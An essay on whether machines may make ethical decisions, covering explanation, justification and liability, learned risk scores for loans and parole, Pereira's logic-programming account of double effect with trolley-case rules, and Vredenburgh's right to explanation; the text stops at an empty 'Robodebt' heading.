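# Explanation, justification and liability as conditions for letting machines make ethical decisions

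## Explanation, justification and liability, and how a learned model decides

Computer programs now take part in many decisions that people used to make about one another. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists some typical outputs: a declined credit card application, a refusal of bail, a donor organ that goes to another patient, a military target "identified and engaged". The program behind such an output is often a learned model, which means its internal numbers came from fitting past data, not from rules someone wrote by hand. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether to leave moral decisions to such programs. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone must be able to give reasons for each decision, or whether a good record of results is enough.

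One position holds that whoever makes an ethical decision must be able to explain it, justify it and bear liability for the harm it does, and that a machine that cannot meet these conditions should not make such decisions. The computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira (2019) took nearly this position in a public lecture, *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals*. He called the three conditions "essential to morality" and named drones, job selection and driverless cars as the most worrying cases. A drone strike can kill someone who never learns that a program picked the target. Hiring software can shut an applicant out of a job, and a driverless car can put its passengers and everyone else on the road at risk. Each case has an affected person, meaning someone whom the decision is about or puts at risk.

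### Three ways of asking why

People who ask why someone did something may want to know how the act came about, what the agent took to be a good reason for it, or whether it was right. Philosophers call the corresponding reasons explanatory, motivating and normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference between motivating and normative reasons with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The normative reason for the tax may be that it will reduce child obesity, while the ministers' motivating reason may be that some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

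The same example covers all three questions if we add some detail. Suppose the bill passed by two votes after an opposition party split. A parliamentary clerk could reconstruct that from the records without knowing anything about the shares or obesity. A journalist with the ministers' letters could establish their motive without having an opinion on the policy. A health economist could work out whether the tax helps children without knowing who voted for it.

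A person's motive usually helps to explain what she did, so explanation and motive can be hard to tell apart. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes them using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. His belief and his jealousy explain the killing, but his motivating reason is the infidelity itself, which he takes to be a fact. Nothing justifies the killing, because Desdemona was faithful.

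The distinction has practical consequences for machines. Every output of a program has causes, so it always has some causal explanation, even if nobody can find or follow it. It is much less clear that a program has motivating reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats it as an open question how a system that presumably lacks mental states could take part in giving reasons, and Müller thinks asking an AI to explain its reasoning presupposes far more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems. If there is a motive, it usually belongs to the people who built the system or chose to use it.

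An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that it must communicate information that lets a particular audience reach a justified understanding of the decision, not just a feeling of understanding. Whether an account does this depends on what the audience wants to do and is able to follow, so one that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant.

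A justification consists of reasons showing that a decision, or the rule behind it, was right or permissible. It may describe how the decision was made but need not, according to a survey of AI research quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). The definition includes the rule because *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves "justification" for the case for using a model on a whole population, and treats the details of one person's decision under other headings. Ordinary usage is broader and covers individual decisions too. *Making AI Intelligible*, for example, imagines a woman called Lucie, whom a system has rated as high risk, and holds that she is entitled to a justification of that claim about her.

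### Responsibility, answerability and liability

Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, traditionally has two conditions, control and knowledge. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase. He lacked control if a running child pushed him into it, and he lacked knowledge if someone had just put it behind the door he opened. In both cases he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame.

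Answerability means that the people your decision affects can demand your reasons for it. In Duff's account, it comes before blame. Suppose a neighbour drives into your parked car. You would not blame her at once, but you would expect an account, and you could fairly criticise her if she walked off without giving one. She might offer a justification, such as that she swerved because a small boy had run into the road. If she had swerved to avoid a snail, you could believe her explanation and still blame her. Or she might offer an excuse, such as that the steering failed although she maintains the car carefully. An excuse concedes that the act was not the right one but denies that she was at fault.

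Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, applies these ideas to AI. Explainability matters partly because people who use a system should know what they are doing (the old knowledge condition). Coeckelbergh argues that it also matters because the people affected by the system may demand reasons.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to be penalised for it, though Duff also uses the word for being open to moral blame. It often follows fault, but not always. In one English offence that Duff discusses, a person who causes polluting matter to enter controlled waters is guilty even if she could not reasonably have known it. Duff considers such convictions unjust. Other statutes are less strict. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, someone found with a controlled drug can escape conviction by proving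 that he had no reason to suspect what it was, so he must answer for the drug but is not automatically guilty.

Coeckelbergh assumes that machines cannot be responsible because they lack freedom and consciousness, and that responsibility stays with people. But it can be hard to identify which people are responsible. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the candidates included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.

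### From past cases to a score

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three forms of automation. In the simplest, which involves no learning, programmers translate existing rules into software, as when an agency codes its eligibility rules for benefits. The second uses machine learning to imitate human judgements, such as the grades teachers gave past essays. In the third, an organisation picks an outcome it cares about, such as whether borrowers repay, and a computer finds the patterns in past data that best predict it. Most contested decisions about credit, bail and hiring involve this third form.

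The procedure starts with a table of past cases. Each row records what the lender knew about one borrower when she applied (income, existing debts, years in the job) and whether she later defaulted (1) or repaid (0). A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that uses the application information to make a good guess at the outcome. One classic method, least squares, adjusts the formula to make the sum of the squared gaps between guesses and outcomes as small as possible. For a borrower who defaulted, a guess of 0.3 adds 0.49 to that sum, while a guess of 0.9 adds only 0.01.

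*Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, writes the ideal result as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among people whose recorded features X have the values x. The chapter calls this a "statistical lookup table". For diabetes, the table's entry for people who are 1.76 metres tall and weigh 68 kilograms would be the share of them who have the disease.

No lender could fill in such a table directly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow more than a million combinations, and most of them will match no past borrower. The fitted formula fills the gaps by extending patterns from combinations that did occur. It also relies on the assumption, made explicit in *Classification*, that the population stays fixed and the prediction does not change the outcome. This assumption often fails in real decisions. For example, a warning that a student may drop out can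 prompt extra teaching, which makes dropping out less likely.

The formula yields a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off to turn that score into a decision. As Oliveira (2026) writes in *Risk Scoring, Calibration, and Risk Decisions*, "A predicted probability is not yet a decision." Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* illustrates this with a simplified bank that grants loans to people above a certain credit score and denies them to people below it.

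Where the cut-off should lie depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If refusing a good borrower is as bad as lending to a bad one, the best cut-off for the risk of default is one half. Usually one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default loses it L. A loan to someone with default risk p then earns (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). The bank can estimate p from past data, but the data cannot determine how much weight it should give to the interests of the people it turns away. Somebody chose to give those interests no weight in the formula above.

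### Why a deep network does not read as rules

Some learned models are easy to follow. A small decision tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions that a loan officer could work through with a pencil. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, produces a very different kind of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how information passes through layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. Whenever the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

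A small network for loan applications might take in 50 facts about the applicant, pass them through two layers of 1,000 nodes each, and produce one score. It would have 50,000 weights between the inputs and the first layer, a million between the two layers, and 1,000 leading to the score. Each node multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple curved or kinked function to the sum.

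In hand-written software, an engineer can point to the line that refuses applicants below a certain income, but this network has no such line. Income feeds into all 1,000 nodes of the first layer, where it is combined with the other 49 facts, and the results are combined again in the second layer. How much an extra thousand euros matters can therefore depend on everything else about the applicant. The training algorithm kept whatever changes reduced the error, and nothing in it pushed any single weight to stand for an idea that a person would recognise. Patterns form inside such networks (in image models, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces), but printing out the weights does not reveal them.

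According to Lazar, the largest models weigh billions or even trillions of relations, and their outputs can jump or reverse direction in counterintuitive ways. This inscrutability is one source of opacity, which means that the people concerned cannot follow how a decision is made. Lazar names two others. The first is that companies keep systems secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial program that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The second is that a deployed product has so many parts, from training data to content filters, that no single person understands the whole. Publishing the code would end the secrecy but would not solve the other two problems.

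Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that engineers can check hand-written ethical rules before a system goes into use, but that such rules work best in limited settings that engineers can foresee. Learned methods may cope better with unforeseen situations, but nobody can be sure why the system arrived at a particular solution. Charisi and colleagues conclude that such methods are probably unsuitable for critical systems.

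### Ana's loan

Suppose Ana applies to a bank for a loan. Of the bank's past borrowers, 20% defaulted. The bank's learned model estimates Ana's risk of default at 31%, which is above the bank's cut-off of 25%, so the bank refuses her.

Suppose the model is well calibrated. In lending, as *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* sets out, this means that among borrowers with a predicted risk p, the share who default is p. Then of 100 borrowers like Ana, 31 would default and 69 would repay. The bank turns down all 100, which can still be sensible from the bank's point of view. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the right cut-off is 25%. On 100 loans like Ana's, the bank would earn 69 units from those who repay and lose 93 on those who default.

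If Ana asks how the refusal came about, the bank can truthfully reply that her score was 31 and the limit was 25. This explanation is thin because it leaves out what raised her score from the average of 20 to 31. If the model is a deep network, even the bank's engineers may not be able to tell what did. If she asks about motives, the bank can truthfully say that its managers set the limit to avoid losing money and never thought about her.

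A justification would have to contain more. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, on what an organisation should tell people about automated decisions. They cover the categories of data used and why these are pertinent, how the organisation built the profile and why it is relevant, and how the profile feeds into the decision. Some of these items are explanations in the sense used here, while the reasons why the data are pertinent and the profile is relevant come closer to justification. Even if the bank supplied every item, it would mainly be defending its rule. Whether the rule also justifies refusing Ana, who is more likely than not to be one of the 69, depends on whether figures about a group of past borrowers can be reasons about her.

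The bank is answerable to Ana in any case, because its decision affects her and she can reasonably ask for its reasons. The law determines whether it is also liable. The bank might owe her compensation if the refusal was unlawful discrimination, but it probably owes her nothing if it only misjudged a good borrower.

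## The view that machines must account for their own ethical decisions

Ana could put her questions to the bank's managers, and a court could order the bank to pay her. Pereira asks for something more demanding. He thinks that a machine which makes ethical decisions should be able to account for them itself. His argument comes mainly from two texts, *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, an article from 2020, and *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, a lecture from 2021. Neither text sets the argument out in steps, but a reconstruction close to his wording has five premises and a conclusion:

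1. Whoever makes an ethical decision must be able to explain it, justify it and bear liability for it.
2. Explaining a decision to an affected person means giving reasons that concern that person's own case and circumstances.
3. Justifying a choice means comparing it with the alternatives, including, afterwards, what would have happened if one had chosen differently.
4. Deep learning over big data does neither of these things. It matches a person to a pattern in past cases.
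5. We cannot yet hold an algorithm responsible in the way we hold people responsible.
6. Therefore, we should not hand ethical decisions to deep learning systems.

Premise 1 requires all three abilities, so a machine that lacks any one of them fails. Premise 5 therefore seems to rule out every existing program, including the kind that Pereira recommends.

### Statistical drawers

Pereira calls the groups in premise 4 "statistical drawers". His main example is parole in the United States, where, he writes, judges use at least three programs to help decide whether to release a prisoner. The judges are short of time because the country has so many prisoners (about 0.6% of the population). Such a program draws on records of earlier parolees and whether their parole went well. It places a new candidate in a drawer based on traits such as age, ethnicity, religion and home area, and the judge treats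 the drawer as a quick and easy answer.

Suppose 40 of every 100 past parolees with a certain profile broke their conditions. Two prisoners with that profile now apply for parole. One has finished an apprenticeship and has a job waiting, while the other plans to rejoin his old gang. If the profile leaves out jobs and plans, both men get the same 40% risk estimate. More detailed records would separate these two, but some other pair who differ in relevant ways would still share a profile.

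Pereira also objects that for such programs "the future mimics the past". This could mean that society changes while the records stay the same, which a developer can partly fix by retraining the program on newer cases. Or it could mean that the prisoner himself has changed, in which case retraining helps him only if the change shows up in his recorded features.

He also calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each use of the standard adds another confirmation of it. This is only partly right. A prisoner who is refused parole adds neither a success nor a failure to the parole records, so even if he would have done well, the records never show it. The prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the refusal makes him more likely to reoffend, for example because he lost a job by spending two more years in prison.

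Pereira's remaining objection is that pattern recognisers cannot reason about alternatives. A parole score estimates how often similar people broke their parole conditions under the arrangements of the time. It does not estimate how a particular prisoner would behave in a supervised hostel compared with his old street, or what would have happened if the board had released him a year ago. Pereira is right about scores of this kind, although he wrote before language models that discuss alternatives fluently were widely used.

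### Orders, licences and concessions

Defendants at the Nuremberg trials said they had only followed orders. Pereira does not want machines to be in the same position. He thinks a program should be able to refuse an order to harm people, and he adds in the lecture that this applies to programmed orders as well as spoken ones.

What this would take is hard to say. A program that refuses a harmful command because a programmer gave it a rule against harm is still following instructions, even if they are better ones. More practically, Pereira demands that programmers prove, before a system goes into use, that it will never intentionally harm a human being. He admits that nobody yet knows what such a proof would look like, and that a hacker could still force the machine to do wrong.

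Pereira places responsibility for driverless cars on people. When a car runs someone over, people usually consider blaming its owner or manufacturer. In *From the Machinery of Morality to Machine Morals*, a shorter version of the article, Pereira points out that this overlooks whoever declared the car fit for the road. He argues that a government should specify the tests such a car has to pass, and that if the tests prove too weak, the body that approved the car shares responsibility for the accident. As a warning, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed after the American aviation regulator had delegated quality checks to Boeing.

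Pereira concedes that deep learning suits some tasks very well, such as finding soft-tissue cancers in images where the human eye is not sensitive enough. He does not explain why this case is different, but a plausible reason is that doctors can check whether a tumour is there, while choosing a treatment involves a particular patient's life and wishes. He is much more worried when hurried doctors rely on such programs for a prognosis, partly because the pooled data on a disease like lung cancer come from different populations and from instruments of varying age and precision.

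Pereira also concedes that people do not understand human morality well enough to program it in general. He would start with places that already have well-defined norms, such as hospitals, libraries, nursing homes and the battlefield, and he expects no machine with a general moral capacity soon. He therefore does not promise that his alternative, writing moral rules in a form that a computer can reason with, will replace deep learning everywhere. In most of life, it would leave ethical decisions with people.

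### Rules that a program can trace

Pereira's field is logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. A rule has the form "H ← B", which reads "H if B". The computer answers a question by looking for rules that lead to the answer, then for rules that lead to their conditions, and so on until it reaches facts. Whatever it cannot derive counts as false.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) gives several reasons why logic programming suits ethics. People can read the rules, and because moral rules usually have exceptions, it helps that these logics can withdraw a conclusion when an exception applies. Correlations in data, by contrast, suggest that an outcome will recur without showing why.

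Their survey also shows that the contrast between rules and learning is less sharp than Pereira's argument implies. In inductive logic programming, a computer learns rules from examples, and these rules are as readable as hand-written ones. One such system, EthEl, reminds elderly patients to take their medicine while taking account of several ethical duties. It learned from examples when one action should take precedence over another. Premise 4 therefore applies to deep learning and similar statistical methods, but not to all learned models.

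### Two trolley cases

A test that Pereira developed with the computer scientist Ari Saptawijaya best illustrates his alternative. The test concerns the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine permits some actions that cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but forbids using the harm as a means to the good.

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya judge an action that achieved a goal but also did harm by asking whether the goal would still have come about without the harm. If so, the harm was a side effect. Otherwise, it was a means, and the action is impermissible.

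They apply the test to two bombings, which Pereira and Saptawijaya (2015) also work through in readable rules in *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*. One air force kills civilians to terrorise the enemy into ending the war. Another destroys a military target, which ends the war, and kills the same number of civilians nearby. The test forbids the first raid because the war would have gone on without the civilian deaths, and permits the second because the war would have ended anyway.

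A well-known pair of trolley cases has the same structure, so the method carries over by analogy. In both cases a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the side-track case, as Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, describe it, you can divert the trolley onto a parallel track where one man is standing. In the footbridge case there is no side track, but you can push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. The rules might look like this:

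```
SIDE TRACK
five_saved        ← trolley_diverted
man_hit           ← trolley_diverted, man_on_side_track
trolley_diverted  ← switch_pulled
man_on_side_track

FOOTBRIDGE
five_saved        ← trolley_stopped
trolley_stopped   ← man_hit
man_hit           ← man_pushed
```

The test has three steps. The computer first looks for the action that explains what happened. In both cases the man was hit and the five survived. In the side-track case this happened because someone pulled the switch, and in the footbridge case because someone pushed the man. The computer holds each explanation fixed for the rest of the test.

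Next, it models the case in which the man was not hit. It adds a condition to every rule that concludes "man_hit", roughly "unless something prevents it", and then assumes that something does. It leaves the other rules unchanged. Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer this to deleting the rules, because the program might need them later to justify its answer.

Finally, the computer checks whether it can still derive "five_saved". In the side-track case it can, because pulling the switch sends the trolley onto the other track and the man's death plays no part in saving the five. His death is a side effect, so the test permits pulling the switch. In the footbridge case, nothing stops the trolley if it doesn't hit the man, so "five_saved" becomes false. The test forbids the push because his death is the means of saving the five.

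The same rules can be used to answer questions. A user who asks why the five survived can trace the chain back from "five_saved" to the diverted trolley and the pulled switch. If the user asks why the machine did not push the man, the answer is that pushing him would have saved the five only through the trolley hitting him, which the machine's principle forbids. Pereira and Saptawijaya also propose running the search in reverse: the user names a wrong that occurred, and the program looks for interventions that would have prevented it.

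Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, describe a working prototype called QUALM. It gives each imagined change a time stamp between two real moments, and a later entry can cancel the change, so the record of what actually happened stays intact. When a user asks whether a forest fire would have occurred without the lightning, QUALM returns only "no". A real product would need to turn such output into reasons an affected person could follow.

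### Where the test goes wrong

The test can fail when a result has two sufficient causes. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's example, lightning starts a fire in a dry forest. If there was also a barbecue in the forest, there would have been a fire even without the lightning.

The same thing can happen on the footbridge. Suppose an automatic brake, which the person pushing didn't know about, would have stopped the trolley in time. We add the rule "trolley_stopped ← brake_works" and the fact that the brake works. The five would now have survived even if the man had not been hit, so the test classifies his death as a side effect and permits the push, even though the person still pushed him in order to use his body to stop the trolley.

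Pereira and Saptawijaya deal with a related case, in which two allied countries both bomb civilians, by imagining that neither set of deaths occurred. This works because both causes are harms, but it does not help with the brake, which harms nobody.

The test also covers only one part of the doctrine. As usually stated, double effect requires the good to outweigh the harm. Without that condition, the test would allow someone to save one person by diverting a trolley towards five, because the five deaths would be a side effect.

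Much also depends on how the programmer describes the situation. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticises programs that treat killing the man as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, when the lever only moves the trolley. If a hitman shot the man before the trolley arrived, for example, such a program would still attribute his death to the lever.

The method is still useful because anyone who can read the six rules and one fact in the listing above can find the mistake and propose a correction, which is much harder with a million weights. But the examples are tiny, and someone had already decided what counted as an action, a harm and a goal. A machine working in a hospital or on a road would need far more rules, and errors in them would be harder to spot.

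### A hospital robot and a governor

Other researchers have proposed machines that give reasons for what they do. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot that looks after three patients. A patient can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot cannot tell from the call how urgent the task is, because patients might exaggerate to get faster service, so it must rely on probabilities. It can answer the call or recharge its battery.

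Baum and colleagues think the robot needs explicit, ranked principles. If it were programmed to maximise expected benefit, it might leave a patient to die. Suppose the patient needs resuscitation now, and the robot has enough power to do it but not to return to the charger afterwards. The robot may then turn away if several later emergencies are likely enough. Baum and colleagues think people would never trust a robot they had seen do this. In their example, the robot must answer an urgent call. It must recharge if the task is minor and would leave it without the power to return. Otherwise it may either do the task or recharge.

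When the robot does not know which situation it is in, it constructs an argument for each possibility. The strength of an argument depends on how probable the situation is and how important the principle is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot multiplies the two. If the call has a 10% chance of being urgent and the principle about urgent calls has a weight of 100, the argument for answering has a strength of 10. If there is a 90% chance that the task is minor and the battery too low, and the principle about recharging has a weight of 5, the argument for recharging has a strength of 4.5. The robot answers the call because that argument is stronger.

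The robot stores these arguments and later gives them as its explanation. It can report that it went because there was a one in ten chance of an emergency. This explanation is faithful because it consists of the arguments that produced the decision. Baum and colleagues warn that this advantage may disappear if a learned black box makes the choice and another method works out the arguments in hindsight, since those arguments might not reflect the true reasons. They leave this problem for later research.

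Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, accept what Baum and colleagues warn against. They propose pairing a black box with a separate program, which they call a governor. The black box suggests an action, and the governor searches a formal code of law and ethics, laid down by regulators, for reasons that would make the action legitimate. They point out that people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards, and that society can ignore the original motive if the act and the reasons meet its standards. They conclude that the black box need not be transparent as long as the system produces acceptable reasons. Even a second neural network could supply those reasons, although its workings would also be hidden.

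This separates justification from explanation completely. The ministers who taxed sugary drinks could correctly cite child obesity as a justification, whatever their actual motives. Similarly, a governor at Ana's bank might find that her debts were high enough to justify a refusal under the bank's code, even though her postcode had actually raised her score. The refusal might be defensible, but Ana would be wrong about how it came about and would not know that she had grounds to complain about the use of her postcode.

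A governor is more useful for blocking actions. If it can block any action for which it finds no acceptable reason, it protects people even when its reasons don't match how the black box works. How much it protects them depends on its code, because a governor will block very little if the code contains an acceptable reason for almost any refusal.

### Who has to give the reasons

In the parole example the judge makes the decision, so premise 1 applies to the judge. He could look at the score, read the prisoner's file, and then give his own reasons, which he is prepared to defend. Pereira complains that busy judges let the program decide for them. That is a fault in how courts use the program, and Pereira himself says the problems lie both in algorithms and in their use. He also reports the reply that tired judges decide badly without such help.

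A driverless car has no time to consult anyone, but its manufacturer can afterwards defend the rule that the car should brake for anything shaped like a person, and can pay compensation when the car fails to do so. The car needs no special abilities for either. But the manufacturer can explain why the car did not brake for a particular pedestrian only if the design lets engineers trace what happened.

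Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, agree with Pereira that ethical decisions must be explainable with reasons. They add that a robot might make the right choice in a complicated case and still look wicked to people who cannot follow its calculation. Explanations may therefore also protect good decisions from mistaken blame. They hold designers and owners responsible for rules the designers wrote, but place more of the burden for mistakes on the robot if it learned its rules from experience.

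The claim about learned rules is hard to accept because a company could reduce its own responsibility by choosing a less predictable method, and the robot has no money to compensate anyone. Pereira's licensing proposal works better because it adds a public authority to the people who must answer for the car.

It also suggests a better reading of premise 5. No machine can bear liability today, so if the machine itself had to meet all three conditions, Pereira's own programs would fail. If it is enough for the people behind the machine to meet them, his programs can pass, but so can some statistical ones. The conclusion would then be that nobody should use a machine for ethical decisions unless some person or institution can explain, justify and answer for what it does. This is weaker than Pereira's claim and much easier to defend.

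### Whether a traceable rule is a justified one

A program can explain its decision completely without justifying it, because the rule it applied may be a bad one. If a bank's software contained the line "refuse ← lives_in_north_district", a refused applicant could learn exactly why she got no loan, but where she lives would not justify the refusal.

Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and a diverted trolley will stop only because it hits a heavy man sitting on the track. Without the collision the five would die, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. Many philosophers still think diverting it is permissible, as did 56% of respondents in a psychology study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite.

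The philosopher F. M. Kamm proposed a refinement, the doctrine of triple effect, to account for this judgement. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. To apply it, Pereira and Saptawijaya's program checks whether anyone had to put the man in the trolley's path. He was already there, so triple effect permits diverting the trolley. If someone has to push him onto the loop first, both doctrines forbid diverting it.

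The same rules about tracks and trolleys therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the loop case, depending on which doctrine the programmer adds. The program can display every step in both cases, but the display doesn't help us choose between the doctrines. Saptawijaya and Pereira state that they aim to show that logic programs can express such views, not to defend the doctrines or resolve the dilemmas.

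The method therefore provides an explanation, plus a partial justification for people who already accept the principle. The principle itself has to be justified through argument, and writing it down lets a hospital's ethics committee debate it before the robot starts work and a patient challenge it afterwards.

### Deep learning or statistics in general

Pereira directs his criticism at deep learning, but he offers no evidence that the parole programs use it. He cites articles by the news organisations ProPublica and WIRED and does not describe the programs' inner workings. He describes a record of past parolees sorted by profile, which a clerk could have compiled by hand. In the lecture he moves within a few lines from deep learning to "statistical methods" in general. The parole example supports his case only if his target is all statistical decision-making.

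Suppose a parole board uses a points system. A prisoner gets two points for being under 25, one for each earlier breach of parole, and one for having no job offer. The board refuses parole to any prisoner with four points or more, a group in which 40% of past parolees broke their conditions. A 23-year-old man with one earlier breach and no job offer has four points, so the board refuses him.

The board can show him the whole sum. He can point out that the breach was a clerical error, or find an employer and come back with three points. The sum also shows what would have changed the decision, but not how he would behave if the board released him. Nothing in this system is opaque, yet it still sorts him into a group, just as a deep network's score would. Of every 100 people previously in that group, 60 kept to their conditions.

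## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

The parole board could show the prisoner how his points added up, so the points system did not need to produce an explanation. He could use the sum to contest the refusal or prepare his next application. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that people are owed reasons for decisions about them because reasons make such responses possible. They place the duty to give reasons on the institution that makes the decision, whether it uses a deep network, a table of points or a clerk with a rulebook.

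*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) gives the most complete version of this view. It opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh compares his case to that of teachers in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging others by a measure they could not explain.

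### Three conditions for a right

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers are free to do. Such limits are a burden, so she follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in setting three conditions for them. A limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning it protects that interest better than the alternatives would. Its burden must also be tolerable, meaning nobody affected, including the decision-makers, could reasonably reject the limit.

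The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of three abilities. Representation is the ability to have an institution take your interests into account when it makes its rules. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions put right. Agency is the ability to plan your life so that you meet the rules. Josef K. has none of these. He has no say in the law, he cannot contest a charge he has never heard, and he could not have avoided it by behaving differently.

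Ana is better off than Josef K., but her bank has told her only her score and the limit. If the bank uses postcodes, she cannot object to this without knowing about it. If its records include a debt she has already repaid, she cannot correct them. She also does not know what to change before she applies again.

Vredenburgh thinks that representation and accountability usually require a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. Her example is the US Federal Communications Commission, which in 2017 invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If the commission had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it. American agencies therefore publish the reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for comments.

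Vredenburgh thinks agency calls for a causal explanation. She wants institutions to tell people what generally brings about the result a rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, rather than the causal history of one decision. This is partly because people who know only which measurements count may try to improve those measurements instead of the result itself. For instance, a university can climb a ranking by building sports facilities without making its students any better off.

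The right applies only against hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Criminal courts are one example, and Vredenburgh also includes private institutions that control goods people can hardly do without. In a hierarchy, a few people have authority over many others, and knowledge of the rules is scattered among the staff. An outsider therefore cannot overrule a decision or work out alone how it was made. A chess club owes a rejected applicant much less explanation. The argument applies whether or not an institution uses computers.

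### Kyle Behm's job tests

Someone might accept all this and still think that people need only evidence of a mistake, which is easier for an institution to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm's case seems to support that view. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but nobody had complained about his behaviour at work since then. Although no employer had explained anything to Behm, what his friend told him was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US federal agency.

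Vredenburgh replies that it was enough because of Behm's father. Most people in Behm's position would not have filed a complaint, because someone without legal training can rarely tell whether a factor is a bad reason for a decision. Suppose a woman learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score. She probably does not know that the employer takes the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. If the employer had to state this reason, she could dispute it.

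This shows that bare evidence is often useless, but it doesn't show that other applicants in Kyle Behm's position lacked an explanation more than anything else. A lawyer who charged them nothing could have done as much with the word "red" as Behm's father did. Still, to pursue the case, the lawyer would eventually need the employer's reasons for using the test, including what it measures and why that matters for the job.

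Vredenburgh also says that the example does not show that employers must explain all or most of their choices. US discrimination law requires a justification only when the statistics look suspicious. By one rule of thumb, they look suspicious when an employer hires one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. A shop that hires 30% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants may have to defend its method, because the women's rate is two thirds of the men's.

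### Making explanations both accurate and usable

The condition about the burden on decision-makers is the hardest to meet. An explanation has to be true, or people will waste effort acting on it, and they have to be able to understand it. It is hard to do both with a complicated system. Only experts, and people who can afford to hire them, could use a full account of a network with a million weights, while a short account may leave out what mattered to the decision. The institution could write a separate explanation for each person, fitted to what she needs and can follow. But it would have to document every decision in detail and collect a great deal of information about her, and Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers could reasonably refuse to do that.

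She proposes instead that institutions explain their rules at a high level and that people get free help from experts. Her "rule-based explanation" gives the rule and the reasons for it without tracing how the computer processed one application. Such an explanation is easy to give for a decision tree. For a neural network, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same outputs as the network on new cases. The bank can keep the network for its decisions and use the simpler rules to explain them.

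Her example of a free expert is the welfare caseworker. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices denying them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which document or signature was missing. Such experts mostly need to know how the institution works, so one of them can help many people. Because they see many cases, they can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as a personality test that repeatedly excludes people with the same illness.

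The simpler model is a weak point because it can give the wrong reasons for a decision. Suppose its rules agree with the bank's network on 95 of 100 new applicants. For the other five, the rules lead to a different decision from the network's, so they cannot be the reason for the network's decision. If Ana is among the five, she might spend a year paying off a debt that never counted against her. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simplified model can give people an illusion of understanding and so make unfair decisions easier.

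She responds that the requirement varies with the stakes. When the stakes are low, people have no right to an explanation. If an institution imposes serious harms on people, or controls things to which they are entitled, it may not use an opaque procedure that prevents them from finding out how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, she accepts more abstract explanations as long as the competitors are equally well placed. She treats credit as an entitlement when discussing US law, which requires lenders to give their main reasons for every refusal. A bank whose network is too complicated to summarize accurately might therefore have to use a simpler model for people like Ana.

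### Robodebt

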